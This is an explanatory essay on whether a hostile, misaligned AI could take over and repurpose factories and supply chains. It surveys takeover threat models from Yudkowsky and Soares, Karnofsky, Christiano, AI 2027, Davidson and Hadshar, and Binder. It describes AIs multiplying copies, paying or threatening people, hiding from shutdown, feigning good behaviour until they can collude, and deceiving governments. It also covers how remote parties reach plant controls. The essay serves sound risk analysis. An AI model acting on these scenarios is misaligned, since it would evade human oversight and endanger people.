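# How Far a Hostile AI Could Repurpose Real-World Manufacturing

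## What it would take to repurpose a factory

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take control of the world from people. In most such scenarios the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and hostile, meaning those goals conflict with human interests. The AI starts as software, but to hold on to power it would eventually need chips, electricity and machines that can move things. People who write about takeover often assume that it could get all of these from existing industry.

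A car plant can't be copied in minutes the way a program can. Writers hold roughly three views on how fast and how far an AI that sought physical power could get industry to make things for it. Some think that today's factories and workers would be enough for an AI to start from. Others expect people to build a highly automated industry for their own reasons, which an AI could later seize. A third group thinks that the physical world would hold an AI back for a long time, however clever it was. They disagree partly because they use "controlling" a factory loosely, to mean several very different achievements.

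### Five levels of physical capability

An AI might stop a plant, operate it as built, convert it to another product, expand it, or run it and its supply chain without people. Hyundai's electric-car plant near Savannah, Georgia, can serve as an example. An on-site report in Fortune (2025) described 1,200 workers alongside hundreds of robots that stamp steel, weld and paint bodies, and park the finished cars. A vehicle came off the line about once a minute.

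Stopping this plant is the easiest of the five. Cars move through the line in sequence, so if the paint ovens, the conveyor, or the computer that sets the order of the seats fails, everything behind the failure soon backs up. Attackers have already stopped real plants through their computers.

Operating the plant as built means that it keeps making cars, but the AI decides how many, in what order and for whom. This is much harder, because everything has to work at once and the 1,200 people have to keep turning up. They might well do so if they believed the orders were legitimate, or if the owner had already put the AI in charge of the plant. How useful this level is to an AI depends on the product, since a plant that already makes robots or chips may need no conversion.

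To make the plant produce something other than cars, the AI would need new tools, parts and suppliers. Expanding the plant would require construction. Hyundai took less than two years from breaking ground on the $7.6 billion site to building its first car for sale, according to Fortune (2024). When the company later announced more capacity there, its chief executive, Jose Munoz, called the expansion "like building a new plant".

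Running the plant without people is a much larger task, because it involves the whole supply chain. Hyundai and its battery partner plan to employ 8,500 people on the site, and according to Assembly Magazine, outside suppliers account for more than 6,900 new jobs. Those suppliers depend on steelworks, chip plants, power stations and mines, each with its own staff and spare parts. An AI that could replace all of that labour would be self-sufficient, meaning its machines could maintain themselves and build more machines even if no humans were left.

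Evidence for one of these levels is not evidence for the next. Halting a production line takes only one failure, while running it requires thousands of things to keep working, so an intruder's success at halting a line tells us very little about whether they could run it. A company that converts a plant in a few months relies on engineers, toolmakers and willing suppliers, so its speed doesn't show what an AI could do without them. An AI also wouldn't have to reach the levels in order. If it had money, it might pay a firm to convert a plant without ever accessing the plant's computers.

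### How a plant runs, and what a remote party can reach

The machinery in a modern plant is controlled by operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The US standards agency NIST describes the basic unit as a control loop in its September 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures something, such as the temperature of a paint oven, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor. On a car assembly line, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. These loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, with very little human involvement.

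Supervisory computers send target values to many controllers at once, and operators can monitor the process and change those targets on their screens. Business software determines what the plant will build next and which parts to buy. Assembly Magazine reported that the Georgia plant uses AI and real-time data in order collection, procurement, logistics and production, and has more than 850 robots and 300 automated vehicles on its floor.

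How much work is left to people varies from shop to shop. In the press and body shops they mostly monitor, control and maintain the machines, according to *Status quo, trends and challenges*, an overview of car production from Automotive Manufacturing Solutions. Robots also do most of the painting. Final assembly remains the most labour-intensive stage, because the variants differ, some joints have to be made by hand, and someone has to judge quality. Even at its Georgia plant, Hyundai chooses assembly robots for particular jobs, such as placing a component precisely with the help of cameras. It has scheduled humanoid robots for January 2028, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Hyundai reshapes vehicle production at Metaplant America*. Beyond the line, people unload trucks, clear jams, repair machines and approve purchases.

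A remote party could in principle reach much of what runs a factory. Operational technology (OT) once ran on isolated, specialised hardware. NIST describes how plants have since adopted standard computers and network protocols, connected OT to their business systems, and opened it to remote diagnostics and maintenance. At a fully connected plant, someone off site could therefore reach the purchasing software, the production schedule, the operators' screens and the programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Plants differ widely in how much they have connected and how well they defend those connections.

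Some barriers remain physical. Plants with dangerous processes have safety systems that force equipment into a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. These systems are often independent of the ordinary controls, although some newer ones exchange data with them. NIST also advises owners to keep the key switch on a PLC in the "Run" position except during programming. On many models, this blocks changes to the program until someone on site turns the key. Network access also does not supply materials or equipment, so an attacker could make a robot weld in a different place but could not fit it with a gripper that the plant does not own.

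Plant owners make changes slowly. They often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, they test new software at length before trusting it, and they keep equipment for 10 to 15 years or more. A hostile AI would have no reason to follow their administrative procedures. If it was trying to produce goods, it would still have reason to test its changes, because untested changes to a line can easily produce scrap and break machines. It could skip the testing if it was only trying to stop the plant.

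### Dedicated, flexible and reconfigurable systems

Production engineers were working on how to convert factories long before anyone connected the problem with AI. Their employers wanted to keep up with the market, and a line that takes years to design and build is a poor match for a product that sells for three years. Koren, Heisel and colleagues (1999), in *Reconfigurable Manufacturing Systems*, observed that computer-aided design had cut the time needed to develop a product, but the time needed to design and build its factory and get it running properly had not fallen comparably, so the factory had become the bottleneck.

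Koren and colleagues compared the two kinds of system that manufacturers used at the time. One, the dedicated line, typically makes a single part, with several tools cutting at once. It makes that part cheaply as long as demand holds up, but can make almost nothing else. They cite a study of one maker of car components whose dedicated lines ran, on average, at only 53% of capacity. An AI looking for spare capacity would gain little from those lines unless it wanted the same parts.

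A flexible system consists of general-purpose, programmable machine tools that can make many different parts. The case for quick repurposing is strongest here, because any part that fits inside the machine could potentially be made on it. However, these machines cut with one tool at a time, so output is lower, and buyers pay for abilities they may never use. On the machines of 1999, owners could load a new program for a part but could not change the underlying control software or the hardware.

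Koren and colleagues proposed a reconfigurable system to combine the output of the dedicated line with some of the flexible system's range. Their definition covers only systems designed from the outset for rapid change in structure, hardware and software, so that engineers can adjust capacity and function "within a part family", meaning among parts similar enough to share machinery. They warn that reconfiguring a system not designed for this will be "lengthy and impractical". *Reconfigurable manufacturing systems* (Koren, Gu and Guo, 2018) traces the idea to the mid-1990s and describes a commercial purpose, which was to respond faster to unforeseen changes in demand.

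The 1999 paper lists five properties that such a system needs:

- Modularity: the major components, from machine axes to control software, are separate units.
- Integrability: the units have interfaces through which engineers can join them quickly.
- Customization: each machine has only the flexibility that its part family requires, which keeps the cost down.
- Convertibility: operators can switch the system from one batch or product to another in a short time.
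- Diagnosability: the system detects bad parts quickly, so that engineers can tune a rearranged line before it has produced a heap of scrap.

Convertibility is the property most relevant to a takeover, and later authors have broadened the term. *Vision principles and impact of reconfigurable manufacturing systems* (2013) applies it to any easy transformation of existing machines and controls to suit new requirements. *Reconfigurable Manufacturing*, which classifies the elements that make systems convertible and scalable, uses it for both quick changeover between existing products and adaptability to future ones. The same work counts scalability, the ability to add capacity in small steps, as a sixth core property.

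Real factories are far less reconfigurable than the theory would allow. In 1999, Koren and colleagues knew of no system designed from the start to be reconfigurable. The closest precedent was a Japanese government project that began in 1977 and led to a test factory in Tsukuba in 1983. The plan was to store machine modules in a warehouse, assemble them to suit the product, and take them apart afterwards, but it covered only block-shaped parts up to a certain size. *Reconfigurable Manufacturing* still describes industrial use of such systems as rather limited. An AI that set out to repurpose the world's factories would mostly find machines that weren't designed to be switched to other work.

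A very capable AI could probably shorten the delay in reconfiguring a plant, because much of it comes from intellectual work such as choosing a layout, writing programs and tracing faults. Koren and colleagues count 54 possible arrangements for only six machines. Engineers have to assess each arrangement for output, quality and cost, and software can speed up that search enormously. But Koren and colleagues also found that reconfiguration gets harder "the closer one gets to the ironware side". Connecting pieces of software is largely a matter of agreeing on standards, whereas a mechanical joint has to carry force and hold its alignment. Each joint also adds a small error, so a machine rebuilt from good modules may still cut less accurately than before. Better planning reduces the number of attempts, but someone or something must still make the parts, deliver them and install them.

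### Changeover and retooling

A changeover, one of two operations called "switching production", moves a line between products it was designed to make. In the scheme of Koren and colleagues, a batch should take no more than a day, with a short conversion before the next. The conversion involves new tools, part programs and fixtures (the devices that hold a workpiece in place), and sometimes a worker has to adjust an unmotorized part of the machine by hand. Of these, only the programs can be sent over a network. The Georgia plant was building two electric SUV models in 2025, and changing the proportion of each would be a changeover.

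Retooling means replacing or altering a plant's tools, fixtures, programs and layout so that it can make a different product. Ramp-up is the period that follows, from the first unit off the new line to steady output at the planned rate and quality. Tesla is going through both at Fremont, California, where it removed its Model S and Model X car lines to make room for a humanoid robot, Optimus. Its update for the second quarter of 2026 still listed the robot line as under construction. By 21 October, early production had begun, and Elon Musk told investors that the company had installed the "vast majority" of a line for a million robots a year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk said reaching that rate would probably take "a year, maybe longer".

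Tesla had the building, the money and the workforce, but it lacked suppliers. In AllMind's transcript of the previous quarter's call, Musk explained that Tesla could buy wheels, glass and body panels for its cars from existing firms, but that for the robot "there is no supply chain", so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself. His rule of thumb was that the newer the parts, the harder it is to ramp up production. By that rule Fremont is a hard case, and its timetable is not a minimum for every conversion. A product made largely of parts that suppliers already sell should go faster, and retooling times in other industries vary widely. But the Fremont figure is a forecast by a chief executive with every reason to keep it short, for a project that nobody is trying to stop.

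An AI might also hire a firm to do the conversion. Contract manufacturers make goods to other companies' designs, so they routinely set up production lines for new customers. Cloud labs offer a similar service for research. They are automated laboratories whose customers order and monitor experiments remotely through software. In either case, the customer sends instructions and money, and the firm supplies the equipment and staff, though the staff may ask what the order is for.

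## The view that existing industry would be enough to start from

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task, could begin with the industry people have already built. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. They put the argument most directly in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online material to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It comes down to four premises:

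1. AI instances multiply quickly. Once one AI can do something, it can run as many copies as there are computers to hold them.
2. The computers, industrial machines and laboratories that it would need at first already exist, so it doesn't have to invent them.
3. The AI uses this equipment to build the next stage of its own. Existing robots might build better robot factories, for example, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories might make its biotechnology.
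4. It repeats this until it no longer needs people.

Copying an AI requires no manufacturing while there are spare computers. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, and they think an AI population could grow as much in minutes as a human one does in centuries. Someone still has to keep the power stations and data centres running as designed. Once the existing computers are full, more copies require more chips, and the supply is limited by how fast chip plants can make them and how fast new plants can be built.

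The machines already exist, but to use them the AI would have to reach at least the second level, operating a plant as built. It could do this by breaking in, placing orders as a customer or running the plant with the owner's permission. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, who calls the world's machines "dry powder" because "easily reprogrammable devices" control them. That description fits the controllers better than the presses and fixtures around them.

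To build the next stage, the AI would have to convert or expand plants, and the difficulty depends on what it wants to make. Making more of a robot that is already in production takes extra shifts and perhaps a second line. A new design brings the problems Tesla had with Optimus, which were retooling and missing suppliers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to develop molecular machinery later, which they discuss in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. As evidence that such bootstrapping is possible, they point to humans, who started out naked on the savannah and ended up with factories. That took people many thousands of years. An AI with a better mind and an existing industrial base would surely be faster, but nobody could tell from the comparison whether it would need weeks or decades.

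The last premise concerns the fifth level, self-sufficiency. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra takes this to include mines and chip plants as well as factories. An AI that killed everyone before it had all this might destroy itself too, as the research group AI Impacts points out in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). So it would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working until then. The argument allows for this, since Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the AI could rely on human infrastructure for as long as it needed to.

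### How far thinking can replace testing

How long that would be depends mostly on how quickly a very capable mind can solve engineering problems. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that minds a thousand times faster would develop technology a thousand times faster. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes. Even with a faster car, the trip would take at least an hour.

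The same arithmetic applies to a factory. Suppose converting one takes two years, and nine-tenths of that time is spent thinking. An AI that thought instantly would still need about ten weeks for the rest. If only half the time were spent thinking, the AI would need a year.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI could shrink the physical part as well. Data that people have already collected may contain the answer to a question, so that no new test is necessary. The AI could also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel, use its early experiments to build faster equipment, or design a device that works whichever of its guesses turns out to be right. They give examples from human science:

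- The Human Genome Project had a schedule of 15 years and a budget of $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment.
- Engineers can't easily repair a space probe after launch, so they put great effort into getting it right beforehand.
- Astronomers tested Einstein's theory of general relativity on new data at the solar eclipse of 1919, but it already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, and careful thinkers could tell before the eclipse that it was correct.

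These examples do show that thought can replace some experiments. The genome project is the most relevant to industry, because people sped up a large physical project by working on its bottlenecks, although it still took 13 of its planned 15 years. But none of the three is much evidence about ramping up production, where the difficulty is making the ten-thousandth unit as good as the first, at the planned rate. Einstein was explaining nature and didn't have to manufacture anything, and space probes are usually built singly or in small numbers.

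Yudkowsky and Soares also have reasons to expect an extremely capable mind. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) lists several, including that people can hold very little in working memory and that evolution never selected their brains for science. It also cites the board game Go, in which AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within a year. But a computer can finish a game of Go and see who won without doing anything physical, which it can't do with a production line.

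In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) accepts that the shortcuts they describe could speed up research a great deal. He doubts that these shortcuts would make it easy to invent something like microscopic self-replicating factories, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's takeover story, an AI called Sable overcomes a series of obstacles, and he thinks people could have made each one harder to overcome, for instance through better security at AI companies and biological laboratories.

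### Winning with numbers and money

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks AIs could defeat humanity without superhuman engineering, because there would be so many of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his site Cold Takes, he imagines AIs that can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer.

His estimate starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that each copy then uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. Whoever trained the AI could therefore use the same amount of computing to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces,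 including reserves.

Karnofsky expects the AI copies to earn money through research, software and trading, and to spend it on computers to run more copies, until there might be billions of them. They could get people to help by paying, persuading or threatening them, and through these allies acquire property where the AIs would be safe from shutdown. There they could build factories and military equipment until they could overpower everyone else.

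For most of this plan, the AIs would only need data centres and chip plants to keep operating as built. To raise an army, they could buy robots and drones from existing factories, but to outmatch the world's militaries they would probably have to convert or expand plants. They wouldn't need a supply chain that runs without people until after they had won, because they would have human workers until then. Karnofsky's version therefore requires less than Yudkowsky and Soares's, and many readers will find it more plausible because people with money and a cause have always been able to hire others and buy equipment.

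However, his calculation doesn't account for physical equipment. Three hundred million extra engineers would have to share the machine tools that exist now, and they couldn't make concrete set any faster. A rich customer can outbid others for a factory's output, but an order large enough to equip an army would be hard to miss. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate against people, and deliberately leaves aside whether they would. Kraus points out that by the time a superintelligence appears, there could be billions of other highly competent AI agents, some of which might help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might collude with one another instead.

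### Whether they need to name a route

Neither argument covers which plants the AI would use, in what order, or how long each step would take. Karnofsky offers a range of possibilities and calls them speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse on principle to predict a route. They explain in *Resources for Part II* that each choice in a story about the future may look plausible, but a few such choices are enough to make the whole story very unlikely. They still think they can predict the ending, because many paths lead to it. *Why did you pick this setup?* compares predicting the details to predicting the exact weather a month from now.

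Their favourite analogy is chess. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* says they couldn't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, but could easily predict that it would beat them. So they present the story of Sable as an illustration, and *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes it as an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. In Yudkowsky's own best-known example, an AI gets its first tools by ordering from commercial laboratories. He similarly calls this a "lower-bound model", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Contra EY*, meaning that a real superintelligence would find something at least as good.

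The argument that many unlikely routes can add up to a likely outcome is sound if the routes are independent. A route with ten steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of working, but with 20 such independent routes, the chance that at least one would work is about 90%. Routes to physical power are not independent, however. If all 20 required the AI to convert factories within months, and that had a 50% chance of being possible, the chance that any of them would work could not exceed 50%, however many more such routes were added. The chess analogy has a similar weakness because it assumes that the AI would start with enough resources, which is largely what the dispute about manufacturing is about. Stockfish wins from an equal position, but even a mediocre player could beat it if it started with only a king and three pawns.

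Critics complain that nobody can test a claim that doesn't specify a route. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that whenever one road to extinction is closed off, another appears, so no amount of evidence is ever enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, make a related charge against the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Their main target is Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about AI motives, but their standard, that a theory about future superintelligence should also make testable predictions about earlier systems, applies just as well to claims about factories. If existing industry is enough to start from, weaker AIs ought to show some early signs of it, such as unusually fast conversions in plants whose owners let AI plan the work.

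Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, argues that even slightly different takeover stories call for different research and policy. Laboratories could screen their customers to guard against an AI that orders biological materials by post, but this would do nothing about an AI that took over robot factories.

A team at the think tank RAND studied particular threats to human survival. In Scientific American, a member of the team reports that each would be immensely hard for an AI to carry out, since the AI would need, among other things, to control key physical systems and keep operating without people. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry, because it could have billions of years to cause extinction. If so, the time it takes to retool a factory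 matters mainly before a takeover, while people can still respond, and only if the AI has to make something to gain control.

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, suggests a way to test such claims without predicting what a superintelligence would do. Researchers would choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AIs, and estimate how long those AIs would need to develop it. For example, they might assume a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts. If those AIs could build the technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Epoch AI says almost nobody is doing this work.

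One could also ask how long a hundred million tireless engineers would take to turn a car plant into a robot plant if they had only today's machines and workers to carry out their plans. If the answer were a few weeks, the case for starting from existing industry would be much stronger. An answer of several years would be less conclusive, because a superintelligence might find a shortcut the engineers had missed. But anyone relying on that possibility would at least have to say which part of the work the shortcut would remove.

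## The view that people would build the automated industry first

An AI wouldn't need a quick way to convert factories if people had already converted them and put AI in charge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this is the most likely route to catastrophe. In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he imagined a world in which, before anything goes wrong, AI systems already design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, operate robots and write most code. People still make decisions, but they rely on AI to explain what is happening, and they rely mostly on other AIs to catch one that misbehaves.

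In this scenario, the owners have already converted and expanded the plants for their own profit. An AI that wanted physical power would only have to keep the plants running as built, using passwords it already had.

Christiano expects a takeover to come late and to involve many AIs at once. As long as an AI acting alone would lose because other AIs would oppose it or alert people, even a badly misaligned AI does best by behaving well. Once the AIs could win together, each has a reason to join a takeover if it expects the others to. A war could cause them to switch from behaving well to taking over, and so could a few AIs misbehaving openly, much as a revolt spreads.

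The other AI agents that Kraus hopes would help stop a superintelligence might therefore protect people for years and then all fail together. The most capable AIs would have to share the same fault, which is plausible if companies train them in similar ways. Christiano put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent", and thought that if the problem was real, laboratory experiments would probably reveal it first. A long record of trouble-free factories would be much weaker evidence of safety, because a misaligned AI waiting for its chance would run them just as well as an aligned one.

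### The robot zones of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tells a similar story with dates. In one of its two endings, a misaligned superintelligence called Agent-5 persuades the US military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs tell Beijing the same about the US. Both governments set up special economic zones for new factories, where they waive regulations and let AI act as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI work there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of construction.

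The zones convert existing factories to make robots, and the robots help build better factories. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and in mid-2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

So the AIs attack late in the scenario, long after people have lost control. AI 2027 places the last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the first zone opens. Agent-5 gets its factories because it has already won over the government, and once it has them, it no longer needs people.

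A million robots a month is twelve times the planned rate of Tesla's Fremont line, and Musk thinks the line will take a year or longer to reach that planned rate. *AI 2027* attributes the faster rate to superintelligent management, and cites the conversion of car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. It also points out that the cars a modern plant makes in a year weigh about as much as the plant, so a robot economy might reproduce itself that quickly. That comparison is too generous, because much of a car's weight is steel and parts made by other firms, and a car is much easier to make than a car factory.

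Kokotajlo's team has revised its dates several times, in both directions. A note added to the scenario in July 2025 pushed back the median forecast for an AI that outdoes human programmers by a year and a half. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for a similar milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. These revisions concern software. The robot zones don't open until 2028 even on the original schedule, so nobody can yet check that part against events.

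The team expects robot factories even if things go well. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo described a good outcome for 2030 in which most people live much as they do now, near zones of "hyper-efficient robot factories" that make everything they need. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, describes a recommended course in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and agree to severe limits on robot production. World output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months.

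### Three stages of growth

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, tries to estimate how fast an industry like this could grow. They call it a rough research note. They expect AI to automate mental work first, because companies have plenty of data on it and can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as they have trained one. Physical industry would follow in three stages.

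In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, through three factors:

- Workers become about twice as productive, because an AI follows what each of them is doing through cameras and microphones and gives advice in real time.
- Firms become about three times as productive, which is roughly the lead that top firms have over the average today.
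- About twice as many people do manual work, because AI has taken over office jobs.

The factors multiply to twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. In *The industrial explosion*, a version posted on a forum, they expect the increase within a few years. The increase would need no new robots, so an AI that could persuade or pay people to follow its instructions might gain a great deal of production early.

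Tenfold is probably too high, though. Each factor measures what people or firms produce, but machines often limit how fast a modern plant can run. If every worker at Hyundai's plant in Georgia became twice as good, the paint ovens would still take as long to cure a car body. Top firms may also owe part of their lead to better equipment, which advice can't supply. Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* uses a much smaller gap. It cites US statistics in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants.

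In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the human workers and can collectively make more of themselves. A network of factories makes the parts for the machines that make the parts, so no single robot has to build a copy of itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the stock of robots would initially take to double, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to control it.

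One estimate is based on US manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to nearly half the value of its physical capital. If all of that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, so the estimated doubling time is a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and is twice as productive per hour as an average worker would do about $240,000 worth of work a year, covering its cost in five months. But if the robot population doubled that fast, new factories would have to be built within weeks, at enormous expense. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a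 robot's cost.

Both methods rely on rough adjustments, and different ones could easily give two or three years. Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time at about a year in the main text and at "a few years" at the end of their appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the stock. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines, if they are possible, would build things and could reproduce in days or weeks.

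### Binder's growth calculation

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), took up a project that Karnofsky had started there. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

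Binder combined the US government's 2017 tables, which track 402 industries, with data on the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. He replaced all the workers with robots and computers but left production methods as they were. He then applied a result from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Without trade or consumption, the calculation comes down to finding the largest growth rate *g* that satisfies

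*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

*x* is a list of what each industry produces in a year. *Ax* is the materials, power and services the industries use up, *Dx* is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and *gKx* is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this growth, which is weighted toward machinery, metals and construction.

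An economy with only one good can illustrate how reinvestment works, using made-up numbers. Suppose the good is machinery, and that after replacing what wears out, it yields a surplus of new machinery worth 70% of its own value each year. If all of the surplus is reinvested, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year. A stock growing at rate *g* doubles in 0.693/*g* years, so this one doubles in about one year. If people take half the surplus for other purposes, the rate falls to 0.35 and doubling takes about two years. Delays also slow growth. If each new machine took a year to enter service, doubling would take about a year and a half even with everything reinvested.

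Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. With construction delays included, output still doubles in well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would also achieve little, because there would be nobody to work in them.

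Binder's longer technical post, *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, uses 398 of the industries and adds more obstacles. With costlier mining, an average delay of six months for buildings, and plants working at the pace of a national emergency, the growth rate is 0.59 a year, so output doubles in about 14 months. If every plant could run every hour of the week, doubling would take nine months. With today's working hours and no delays, making robots and their computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only from about 15 months to just over two years.

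Binder thinks these figures are conservative, because the methods of 2017 suited a world where labour was expensive. In part 3 he assumes the automated economy does without offices, builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and goes back to older methods. A steel mill from 1947, for example, used many workers and little machinery, which would make sense if robots did the work. His central estimate then falls to between four and eight months, although he is much less sure of some of these savings than others.

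Chips may be a more serious problem than the tables suggest. A reader of part 1 argued that the most advanced chip plants could plausibly be the main bottleneck because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips account for only a small share of the capital needed and that he was sceptical that the plants were the bottleneck. He conceded that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector of the tables. The tables can show how many dollars of machinery an industry buys, but they don't separate out a kind of machine that only one firm can make.

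### Starting from today's economy

Yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, Binder models how it would shift to the right mix while people kept consuming as much as they do now.

Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from a small base. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries. Since everything needs energy, he treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size. If the economy reinvests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. With slower construction and less reinvestment, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. The number of robots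 grows from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years.

Binder also tested a version of the model in which any existing plant or building could be taken apart and its pieces used elsewhere. This saved a few months at most, even when he assumed that an unrealistically large share of the value could be recovered. Most plants are already making things that people need, and much of the rest of the country's capital is housing, shops and offices, which are of little use for making machines.

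A hostile AI might not care whether people got what they needed, so the first of these obstacles would matter less to it. It still couldn't make much machinery out of houses. But Binder's result concerns the time needed to double an entire economy's energy supply. An AI that only wanted enough robots to win a conflict could need far less, so a few well-chosen conversions might save it more time than they do in the model.

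### What the calculations take for granted

These models measure time from the point when AI can already do all the work. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI controls robots as well as people control their own bodies. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, and points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Their use is good evidence that suitable machines can do skilled work under competent control, but it doesn't show when AI will be that competent, or how long it would take to make robots reliable in thousands of different jobs.

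Binder doesn't think a few hard-to-automate tasks would matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a reasonable argument about economic growth, provided that people can learn the work. But an AI that wanted to get rid of people could still need them for the remaining task. Even a very large industry that is 95% automated can stop within weeks if nobody is left to repair its transformers.

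The models also assume that people allow the build-up and that nobody attacks it. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder objected that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder's answer is that countries would compete. If one bans the robots, another can gain a vastly larger industrial base, and if output doubles yearly, a two-year lead means four times the production. He concedes that regulation would slow the build-up. His argument is strongest if rival states fear each other, and weaker if the main powers fear the AI itself.

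In a January 2026 post, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, robots and industry behind them, that could make more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. She thought one might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. In her predictions for 2026, she gave a 2.5% chance that one would exist by the end of the year.

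This definition requires deployment as well as ability. If people were still building and maintaining power stations, an AI that knew how to do that work might not get robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. She argues that AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can and could take over suppliers that lagged behind. That sounds right for AI developers and chip designers, but it is less obvious for electricity grids and quartz mines, which her definition also covers, because their owners replace equipment slowly.

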